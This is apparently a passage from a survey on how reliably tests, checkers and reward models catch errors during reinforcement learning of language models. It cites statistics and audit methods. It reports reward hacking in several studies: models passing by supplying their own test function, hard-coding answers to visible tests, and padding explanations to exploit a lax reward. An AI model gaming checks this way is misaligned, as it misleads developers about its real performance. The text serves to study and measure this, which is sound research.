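Before training, Zhang measured the *leakiness* of each task. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang ran both the original tests and the extra tests on all of them. Leakiness is the share of programs passing the original tests that fail the extra tests. If 12 of the 16 pass the original tests and three of those 12 fail the extra tests, the task's leakiness is 25%. If the extra tests are taken as the oracle, leakiness is one minus the original tests' precision, so it also depends on how often the model writes a correct program.

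### Where the rewards went

An apparent false acceptance is a program that earns a reward from the original tests but fails the extra ones. During training, apparent false acceptances made up 45.9% of the rewarded programs on tasks the audit had flagged as leaky and 2.1% on the other tasks. The rank correlation between a task's leakiness and its share of apparent false acceptances was 0.80, or 0.79 after Zhang controlled for difficulty. The correlation was 0.81 with DeepSeek and 0.70 with Llama.

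This prediction is easier than it sounds because the audit and the outcome are the same ratio, measured on the same tasks with the same tests. The correlation would be high even if training changed nothing. The audit is still useful because a developer can learn from one round of sampling which tests to repair. About half of the apparent false acceptances came from 18 of the 250 tasks.

The audit is less reliable as proof that a task's tests are sound. Programs written during training exposed gaps in the tests for 74 tasks where the 16 samples had revealed none.

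### How many of the rewarded programs were wrong

An extra test can itself be mistaken, so failing one does not prove that a program is wrong. Zhang therefore classified all 2,821 apparent false acceptances from the Qwen runs, using written rules for each task about which failures to excuse. In one task, the program must find the length of the longest run of capital letters. The expected answers came from a reference solution with a bug, so they are wrong in 48 of the 102 extra tests. For "Aaa", the expected answer is 0 instead of 1. Other tests used inputs that the task did not allow, or timed out programs that were correct but slow.

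As Zhang improved the rules, the share of programs judged truly wrong fell from 68.84% to 59.91% and then 47.57%. Each new rule could only lower the share, by excusing more programs. Zhang therefore trusts the final figure more than the earlier ones, but more rules might lower it again. The final figure's 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because programs for the same task tend to get the same verdict. The share was 45% with DeepSeek and 63% with Llama, whose programs were checked least thoroughly.

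Leakiness therefore predicts where the two sets of tests will disagree, which is not always where the original tests are wrong.

### Performance on new tasks

The Qwen copy trained on the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than the copy trained on the extra tests. On 292 new tasks, with both copies scored on the extra tests, the copy trained on the original tests was 0.20 points behind. Zhang had decided in advance to accept a loss of less than 1.5 points, and the upper 95% confidence bound on the loss was 0.75. Most of the additional reward therefore seems to reflect easier tests rather than greater skill.

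The bound looks less reassuring because training had only a small effect. It raised the Qwen model's pass rate by 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval+, so a loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the gain. When a model learns so little from a run, there are also few opportunities for weak tests to cause harm.

Zhang also measured the leakiness of the new MBPP tasks. On the 47 leaky ones, the Qwen copy trained on the extra tests finished 1.60 points ahead of the copy trained on the original tests, while on the other 81 the gap was close to zero. But Zhang made this comparison after seeing the data, and five tasks accounted for 60% of the gap. There were 106 reasonable ways to define the leaky group, and correcting for that choice gives p-values between 0.09 and 0.39. With DeepSeek, the copy trained on the original tests finished 1.39 points ahead.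 Llama's result was in the same direction as Qwen's but was not statistically significant. Zhang therefore presents the finding only as an association.

### Did training teach these errors or select them?

A policy might learn new ways to pass weak tests, or training might keep rewarding errors the policy already made. Zhang favours the second explanation, which the study calls *selection*.

If the policy were learning to exploit the tests, apparent false acceptances should have become more common. In the Qwen runs, they made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference well within the noise. Preregistered 800-step runs with DeepSeek and Llama showed no increase either, although the Llama runs had about a 63% chance of not detecting a four-point rise.

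Untrained models also made the same mistakes. Zhang picked 11 tasks on which apparent false acceptances persisted and identified the typical wrong output for each. On nine of them (seven when averaged differently), that output was at least as common among the untrained models' apparent false acceptances as among the trained models'. But on at least four of the 11 tasks, Zhang's own rules excuse most or all of the failures, so those tasks are weak evidence about real errors.

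The rewards did sometimes favour errors. In about 12% of the Qwen groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was an apparent false acceptance, so these programs received all the positive reinforcement. Training may have been too short for this to matter. Zhang's published counts imply 6,400 programs per run, or 800 groups of eight. With 250 tasks, each task appeared only about three times in a run, and about six times in the longer runs. Gupta and Joshi class these errors among those that a policy cannot exploit, but the policy had few opportunities to learn to exploit them in these runs.

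Errors that the extra tests caught barely declined either. Over all of training, the Qwen copy with the original tests wrote programs that passed both sets of tests 50.0% of the time. The copy with the extra tests passed those tests 50.4% of the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence about which programs get rewarded, but it provides little evidence about which errors training removes, because training removed few errors of any kind.

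### Errors that work on every task

A trick that works on every task can spread much faster than an error that passes the tests for only one, because training can reward the error only on that task. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, trained a model on programming problems whose grader would run a test function that the model supplied. At the start, 24% of the model's outputs passed this way without solving the problem. Within 40 more steps, the share had risen to 53%.

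The error that spreads during training need not be the most common one at the start. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied problems that showed the model some of the tests. Among the wrong programs that passed these tests, honest mistakes were common at first and hard-coded answers were much rarer, but hard-coding came to dominate. They also found that rewarding cheating on one problem can make it more likely on others, which would favour a way of cheating that works on any problem.

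A forecast also has to account for the training set-up. The same starting model took very different numbers of steps before half of its outputs cheated, depending on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of outputs per problem. *SimHack* is a simulator that learns such effects from a few smaller training runs. After fitting it to 10 runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, Deng and colleagues predicted when cheating would take over in eight set-ups with a 4-billion-parameter model. The predicted median step was off by 11.3%. But the simulator puts all cheats into one category, so it doesn't predict which kind will dominate.

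### Predicting the direction from the starting policy

Li and colleagues tried a simpler forecast that needs no training runs. For each group of outputs, they added up the advantages of the errors that the ordinary tests accept and divided by the group size. In the opening example of eight programs, the three errors that the weaker tests miss each have an advantage of +0.77, so the result is 3 × 0.77/8 = +0.29. If a stricter check catches them, each has an advantage of −0.58, and the result is −0.22. A positive total over many groups means training initially pushes towards these errors.

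Li and colleagues calculated this total on about 1,000 prompts for various ways of rationing a stricter check during training. They used its sign to predict whether the errors would nearly disappear or persist, and were right in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 they had preregistered. The size of the total was a poor predictor of how much cheating remained. One method made the total more negative than another did, but left cheating in 48% of outputs, compared with 31% for the other. The starting models already used the tested loopholes in about a quarter of their outputs, so the method is unproven for errors that are rare at first.

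The same experiments show why whether an error survives training and how well a policy does on new tasks need separate predictions. When the stricter check ran on randomly chosen groups, the policies later cheated on 49% to 62% of their attempts at new programming problems. When it ran first on groups with few passing outputs, the policies almost never cheated. Both sets of policies solved about the same number of new problems.

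*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) makes a prediction about one particular error. Its policy explained why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. Each explanation named which of the request's ten features mattered. A computer can work out the true reasons exactly, so an oracle scored every explanation during training. One faulty reward checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalize naming irrelevant ones. An audit before training found that this reward scored the worse of two explanations higher 21% of the time.

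Arunkumar and colleagues expected the policy to pad its lists, and it did: the average number of features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in another, while the true score fell. Another reward, which checked only that the explanation stated the right decision, also missed padding, but the lists shrank from 6.2 features to 4.6 because padding did not increase the reward. Predicting whether an error will survive training therefore requires knowing both whether the signal misses it and whether it makes the reward easier to get.

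The reward that encouraged padding led to lower scores than the exact reward in all ten repeat runs with other models and software, but the size of the loss varied. On a scale where a perfect explanation scores 1, the loss was 0.22 points in the original runs and between 0.02 and 0.10 in the repeat runs. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several possible causes of this difference, and none accounted for it.

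### Missed errors can shrink anyway

Suppose the tests for one task never check how a program handles invalid input, but the tests for many other tasks do. The policy may learn to validate inputs on every task, and errors in handling invalid input would then become rarer on the first task even though its tests never penalise them.

Moya and colleagues derived a condition that covers such *carry-over*, for an idealised version of training with a signal that accepts every correct output. Let $q$ be the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. It shrinks if

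$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 < 0$$

Here $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ are the directions of change in the model's weights that make correct outputs, accepted errors and rejected outputs more likely, respectively. The first term is negative when there is carry-over, meaning that changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour correct outputs over accepted errors. The second term is never negative, and it grows with $q$ because common errors contribute more to the reward that drives training.

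If the first term is −0.3 and the squared distance is 1, the share of errors shrinks when it is below 30% and grows when it is above 30%. Carry-over can therefore suppress an error while it is rare but fail to suppress it once it is common. All these quantities change as the model learns, so the condition describes only the next small step.

A falling share of errors doesn't always mean fewer errors. In Zhang's longer Llama runs, the share of rewarded programs that were truly wrong fell by about 0.25 points per 100 steps. But the policy was writing more correct programs, and the rate at which it wrote these wrong programs did not clearly fall late in training. The clearer example comes from the arithmetic checkers with built-in flaws, where a policy learned to answer correctly without adopting a rare phrase that would have earned it full reward.

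### Caught errors can survive

An error can survive training even if the signal detects it every time. Penalising a wrong output makes it less likely, but another wrong output may replace it. Training also needs a correct output to reinforce. If the policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, only 0.8% of groups of eight attempts will contain a correct output. In the other groups, every output gets the same score, so the policy learns nothing from them.

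*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that training on a policy's own samples mostly strengthens answers the starting model already favoured, and does little to help it escape a favoured wrong answer when correct ones are rare. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares the share of mathematics problems that trained models solved in a single attempt with the share that the starting model solved at least once in 256 attempts. The starting model's share was more than 40 points higher for every training algorithm tested. Some of its successes may have been lucky guesses, but it could evidently reach many right answers that training did not make reliable.

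Results by type of bug fit this pattern. *ExecuCritic* (2026) finds that training with tests as the reward removes many easy bugs but is less effective against deep mistakes in logic. In *DHRCL* (2026), training reduced syntax errors from 8.0% to 4.8% of programs, crashes from 9.7% to 5.9% and timeouts from 4.8% to 2.9%. Programs that ran but gave wrong answers were still the most common failure, at about 36%.

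One type of error can become more common because training has fixed another. *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (2026) sorted a model's hardware designs from before and after training by type of failure. Errors that stopped a design from compiling became rarer, while designs that compiled but did the wrong thing became more common. Some of these mistakes may have existed before training but gone undetected because the designs didn't compile.

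### The missing experiment

These studies of error types do not report how often the training signal caught each type. To test whether detection rates before training predict which errors survive it, researchers would first sample outputs from the starting policy. An oracle would label every error in each output, including any that another error hides, and the researchers would measure the signal's detection rate for each type. After training, they would label new samples the same way, on both the training tasks and new ones.

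The researchers could train two copies of the policy, one with tests that catch mishandled edge cases but miss slow programs, and the other with tests that do the reverse. A single signal would not be enough, because the errors that tests catch most easily may also be the easiest to fix. If detection affects which errors survive, each error should end up rarer in the copy whose tests caught it. Including an error that both sets of tests miss would help to measure carry-over. Recording how often the starting policy solves each task would show whether caught errors survive mainly on tasks it never solves.

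The labelling would take a lot of work. For each copy, the researchers would need about 2,300 independent outputs from before training and another 2,300 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that an error had fallen from 2% of outputs to 1%. They would need more if several outputs came from the same task. Zhang's rules for classifying a similar number of short programs went through four versions.

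## How precise is such a measurement, and how long does it stay valid?

A critic that catches 45 of 50 planted errors has a measured detection rate of 90%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. This range is a 95% confidence interval. If many auditors each drew 50 errors and calculated an interval the same way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The Wilson formula gives the two ends:

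$$\frac{\hat d + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat d(1-\hat d)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat d$ is the measured rate, $n$ is the number of errors and $z$ is 1.96. A simpler formula, $\hat d \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat d(1-\hat d)/n}$, fails when a signal detects all $n$ errors. For 50 out of 50 it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 93% to 100%.

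A perfect record on a few errors is very weak evidence of a low miss rate. A signal that misses 60% of errors still has a 2.6% chance of catching four in a row, so four catches without a miss can't rule out a miss rate of 60%. Lowering the upper limit on the miss rate to 1% takes 368 catches in a row. Zhang ran into this problem with each of the three models. For each model, one task had a measured leakiness of zero, yet most of the programs rewarded on that task during training failed the extra tests. The audit had almost nothing to check on those tasks, because at most four of the 16 samples had passed the original tests.

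Comparing two signals requires fewer errors if both are tested on the same ones. Suppose one signal catches 90% of errors and the other 85%. With separate samples, an auditor needs about 680 errors per signal for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If both signals run on the same errors, and the better one catches 7% that the other misses while the other catches 2% that the better one misses, about 280 errors are enough.

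### Outputs that share a prompt

These calculations assume that the verdicts are independent, but a checker that misgrades one answer to a prompt will often misgrade the others too. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, studied 24,998 groups of eight answers that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gave to mathematics problems. The checkers' errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53 (interval 0.50 to 0.56).

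The *design effect* measures how much information this correlation removes. For $k$ outputs per prompt with correlation $\rho$, it is $1+(k-1)\rho$, which is 4.71 here. Dividing the number of outputs by 4.71 gives the equivalent number of independent outputs, so a group of eight counts as 1.7, and eighty outputs from ten prompts count as about 17. If a signal catches 90% of those eighty outputs, the interval is 68% to 97%, whereas the formula gives 81% to 95% for eighty independent outputs.

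Sampling more outputs from the same ten prompts would hardly help. Even an unlimited number would give only as much information as 10/0.53, or about 19, independent outputs, whereas one output from each of eighty prompts gives the full eighty. The correlation between outputs from the same prompt depends on the form of the answer. Xin found almost none for answers with units written out, but 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. In a partial run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the overall correlation was 0.66. Some of the correlation may arise because certain prompts are harder, but the audit loses information either way.

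An auditor who doesn't know the correlation can use a *cluster bootstrap*. It draws whole prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the outputs for each one, recalculates the rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. Zhang used this method to get an interval of 36.4% to 60.5% for the share of apparent false acceptances that were truly wrong. Treating the 2,821 programs as independent would have given roughly 46% to 49%. Zhang's interval is as wide as one would expect from about 66 independent programs.

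### Dividing a sample among error types

When some errors are rare and severe, the best sample depends on which detection rate the auditor wants to know. The earlier example had logic mistakes (60% of wrong programs, severity 1), mishandled edge cases (25%, severity 2), slow programs (10%, severity 1) and security holes (5%, severity 20). The table compares three ways to choose 200 examples. The margins are the half-widths of 95% intervals and assume a catch rate of 50% for every type, which gives the widest margins.

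| Sample in proportion to | Logic | Edge case | Slow | Security | Margin, weighted by frequency | Margin, weighted by frequency × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 120 | 50 | 20 | 10 | ±7 points | ±15 points |
| Nothing (equal numbers) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | ±9 points | ±8 points |
| Frequency × severity | 55 | 45 | 9 | 91 | ±9 points | ±7 points |

Equal numbers are a reasonable compromise if the auditor wants both rates. The extra security holes also make the estimated catch rate for that type far more precise. If the tests catch none of 10 holes, the true rate could still be as high as 31%, but if they catch none of 91, it could be no higher than about 4%.

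A small pilot can improve how the sample is split among error types. The most efficient sample size for a type is proportional to its weight times $\sqrt{d(1-d)}$, where $d$ is its catch rate, so types with rates near 50% need more examples. But if the training signal catches none of five security holes in the pilot, this formula would set that type's share to zero, so each type needs a minimum number of examples. Collecting 91 natural security holes would take about 1,800 wrong programs, which is a practical reason to plant the holes instead.

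### Correcting for mistakes by the oracle

A larger sample doesn't correct the oracle's errors. Suppose a policy writes 500 correct programs and 500 wrong ones. The tests accept all the correct programs and 50 of the wrong ones, so their false acceptance rate is 10%. The oracle, a larger test suite, rejects 90% of wrong programs but also 5% of correct ones. It rejects 70 of the 550 programs that the tests accept (45 wrong and 25 correct) and 405 of the 450 that the tests reject. The auditor therefore counts 475 wrong programs, of which the tests accepted 70, and reports a false acceptance rate of 14.7%.

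If the oracle's own error rates are known, the auditor can undo this. Let $\theta$ be the true share of wrong outputs in a batch, $s$ the share of wrong outputs that the oracle rejects, and $u$ the share of correct outputs that it rejects. The oracle then rejects a share $p = s\theta + u(1-\theta)$ of the batch, so

$$\theta = \frac{p-u}{s-u}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for language models that act as judges. In the example, the oracle rejects 12.7% of the programs that the tests accept, and the formula corrects this to 9.1%, or 50 programs. The oracle rejects 90% of the programs that the tests reject, and the formula corrects this to 100%, or 450 programs. The tests therefore accept 50 out of 500 incorrect programs, which matches the true false acceptance rate of 10%.

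The correction divides by the oracle's own Youden's J, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when J is small. Having too few labels can also make the correction unreliable. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the judge's error rates for a film catalogue was estimated from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue were negative.

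The interval should also include the uncertainty in the oracle's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers computed an interval by drawing a new set of papers and new values for both error rates 10,000 times, applying the correction each time.

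The correction assumes that the oracle is equally reliable on outputs that the signal accepts and on those it rejects. This assumption often fails, because a program with a bug subtle enough to pass one test suite is more likely to pass another. Suppose the oracle never rejects a correct program but misses half of the 50 wrong ones that the tests miss. The measured false acceptance rate is then 25/475, about 5%. Correcting with the oracle's overall error rate leaves it at 5%, because the correction scales the counts of wrong programs in both batches by the same factor. As *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out about a similar assumption, more labels would narrow the interval without making the assumption true.

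The remedy is to have an expert recheck some outputs from each of the four combinations of signal and oracle verdicts, including outputs that both accepted. Zhang's rules for excusing failures, for example, could not identify wrong programs that passed both sets of tests.

### How detection changes as the policy improves

Even a precise measurement describes only the outputs the auditor sampled. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models by having them solve problems and judge one another's solutions without seeing the right answers. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. The comparison used only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once, so the choice of problems is unlikely to explain the difference.

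These were different models, not one model at two points in training, and the judge had no answer key. Gupta and Joshi therefore only hypothesize that checkers with answer keys or tests also get worse during training. This is plausible because the contest tests described earlier also caught a smaller share of stronger models' errors.

A detection rate can fall because the mix of errors changes or because errors of the same type become harder to detect. In the example with four error types, the change in mix alone lowered the rate from 75% to 42%. If the catch rate for edge cases also fell from 40% to 20%, the overall rate would be 30%. An auditor can separate the two effects by sorting the new errors into types and applying the old catch rates. This gives 42%, so the further drop from 42% to 30% comes from errors becoming harder to detect within a type.

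Zhou and colleagues found signs of both. Stronger models made fewer surface-level errors, such as contradicting themselves. In the cases they examined, these models also carried an early mistake consistently through the rest of the solution, so the judge had no contradiction to detect.

The false rejection rate can also change. Zhou and colleagues found that judges recognise a smaller share of correct solutions on hard problems, often because they work out a wrong answer themselves and compare the solution with it. Gupta and Joshi report that the share of correct solutions rejected in that study ranged from 0.6% on the easiest quarter of problems to 49% on the hardest. A policy that learns to solve harder problems may therefore go unrewarded for more of its correct solutions.

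The evidence of decline is more direct for learned rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite a fixed process reward model that lost accuracy as training went on. They also cite a run that used the policy's own majority answer as the answer key. In that run, reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why a reward model becomes less accurate as the policy changes. The reward model learns from pairs of responses written by the starting policy, so it fits human preferences best on similar responses. If it can't represent the preferences exactly, more data from the starting policy won't make it accurate on the later policy's responses. They retrained the reward model during the run on the same pairs, giving more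 weight to responses that the current policy was more likely to write. The share of a small Pythia model's summaries that beat a reference rose from 62.9% to 73.6%, as scored by a larger reward model treated as ground truth. But in a single-run comparison, most of the gain came from another change, which let the policy move further from its starting point. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the full method than for the claim that declining accuracy was the main problem.

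A judge's calibration does not always decline during training. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained a small Qwen model with a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. The gap between its estimates and the truth stayed stable over 100 steps and 25,600 answers, but the policy's accuracy on a separate test rose only from 72.2% to 76.8%, so the judge was not tested on a very different policy. When training used only problems that the starting model mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were. The researchers work for the company that built the judge.

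### What to report and when to measure again

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates, or J, on the policy's own outputs before and after training. The report should give intervals for these figures and show an oracle's score next to the training reward. Outputs from another model are a poor substitute. Razin and colleagues found that reward models trained the policy poorly when they were accurate on other models' responses but not on the policy's own.

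An invented example shows what such a report can reveal. Each error rate comes from 400 outputs, all for different prompts.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average training reward | 47% | 67% |
| Outputs correct, according to the oracle | 40% | 55% |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 86% (82–89%) | 69% (64–73%) |
| Correct outputs rejected | 3% (2–5%) | 4% (2–6%) |
| J | 0.83 | 0.65 |

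The policy improved by 15 points, and the tests now miss 31% of wrong outputs, up from 14%. The training reward alone would suggest a 20-point improvement and would not show the higher miss rate.

Under the survey's protocol, the report should also state the signal's exact version and settings, how often it fails to return a valid verdict, and the results of deliberate attacks on any model used as a checker. It should name the model used to search for weaknesses in these attacks, since a stronger one finds more. To make the rates interpretable, it should also give the error types and their weights, the numbers of prompts and outputs, and the oracle's own error rates.

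Measuring the false acceptance rate only at the start and end of training can reveal a problem too late to save the run. In the arithmetic experiments, one checker's rate approached 100% by about step 50, and the human evaluators described earlier were also fooled more often after training. Auditing about 100 wrong outputs, from different prompts, at each saved version of the policy would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the rate from 10% to 25%.

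Some warning signs take very little effort to track. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) suggests watching the distribution of scores, the rejection rate, disagreement between checkers, and outputs with unusually high rewards but weak independent support. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to measure again, but it does not identify the cause. For example, a falling rejection rate could mean that the policy makes fewer errors or that the signal misses more of them. Any change to the signal itself, such as a new prompt for a critic, also calls for a new measurement.

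Audits that run code can be cheap. Rajan spent $14.36 on model calls to search for wrong patches on 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks and check them against the reference fixes. Test inputs for comparing training patches with the reference fixes cost $45.88 for the main collection and $26.75 for R2E-Gym. A later audit of 384 rewarded patches from an NVIDIA dataset cost $2.51. These figures exclude the computing time for running the code. Models made nearly all the judgements.

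Human work takes far more time. Rajan reports that the maintainers of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 faulty tasks, about 50 minutes each. Contractors in the CriticGPT study took about as long to review one piece of code. At that pace, people would need more than 330 hours to check 400 outputs.
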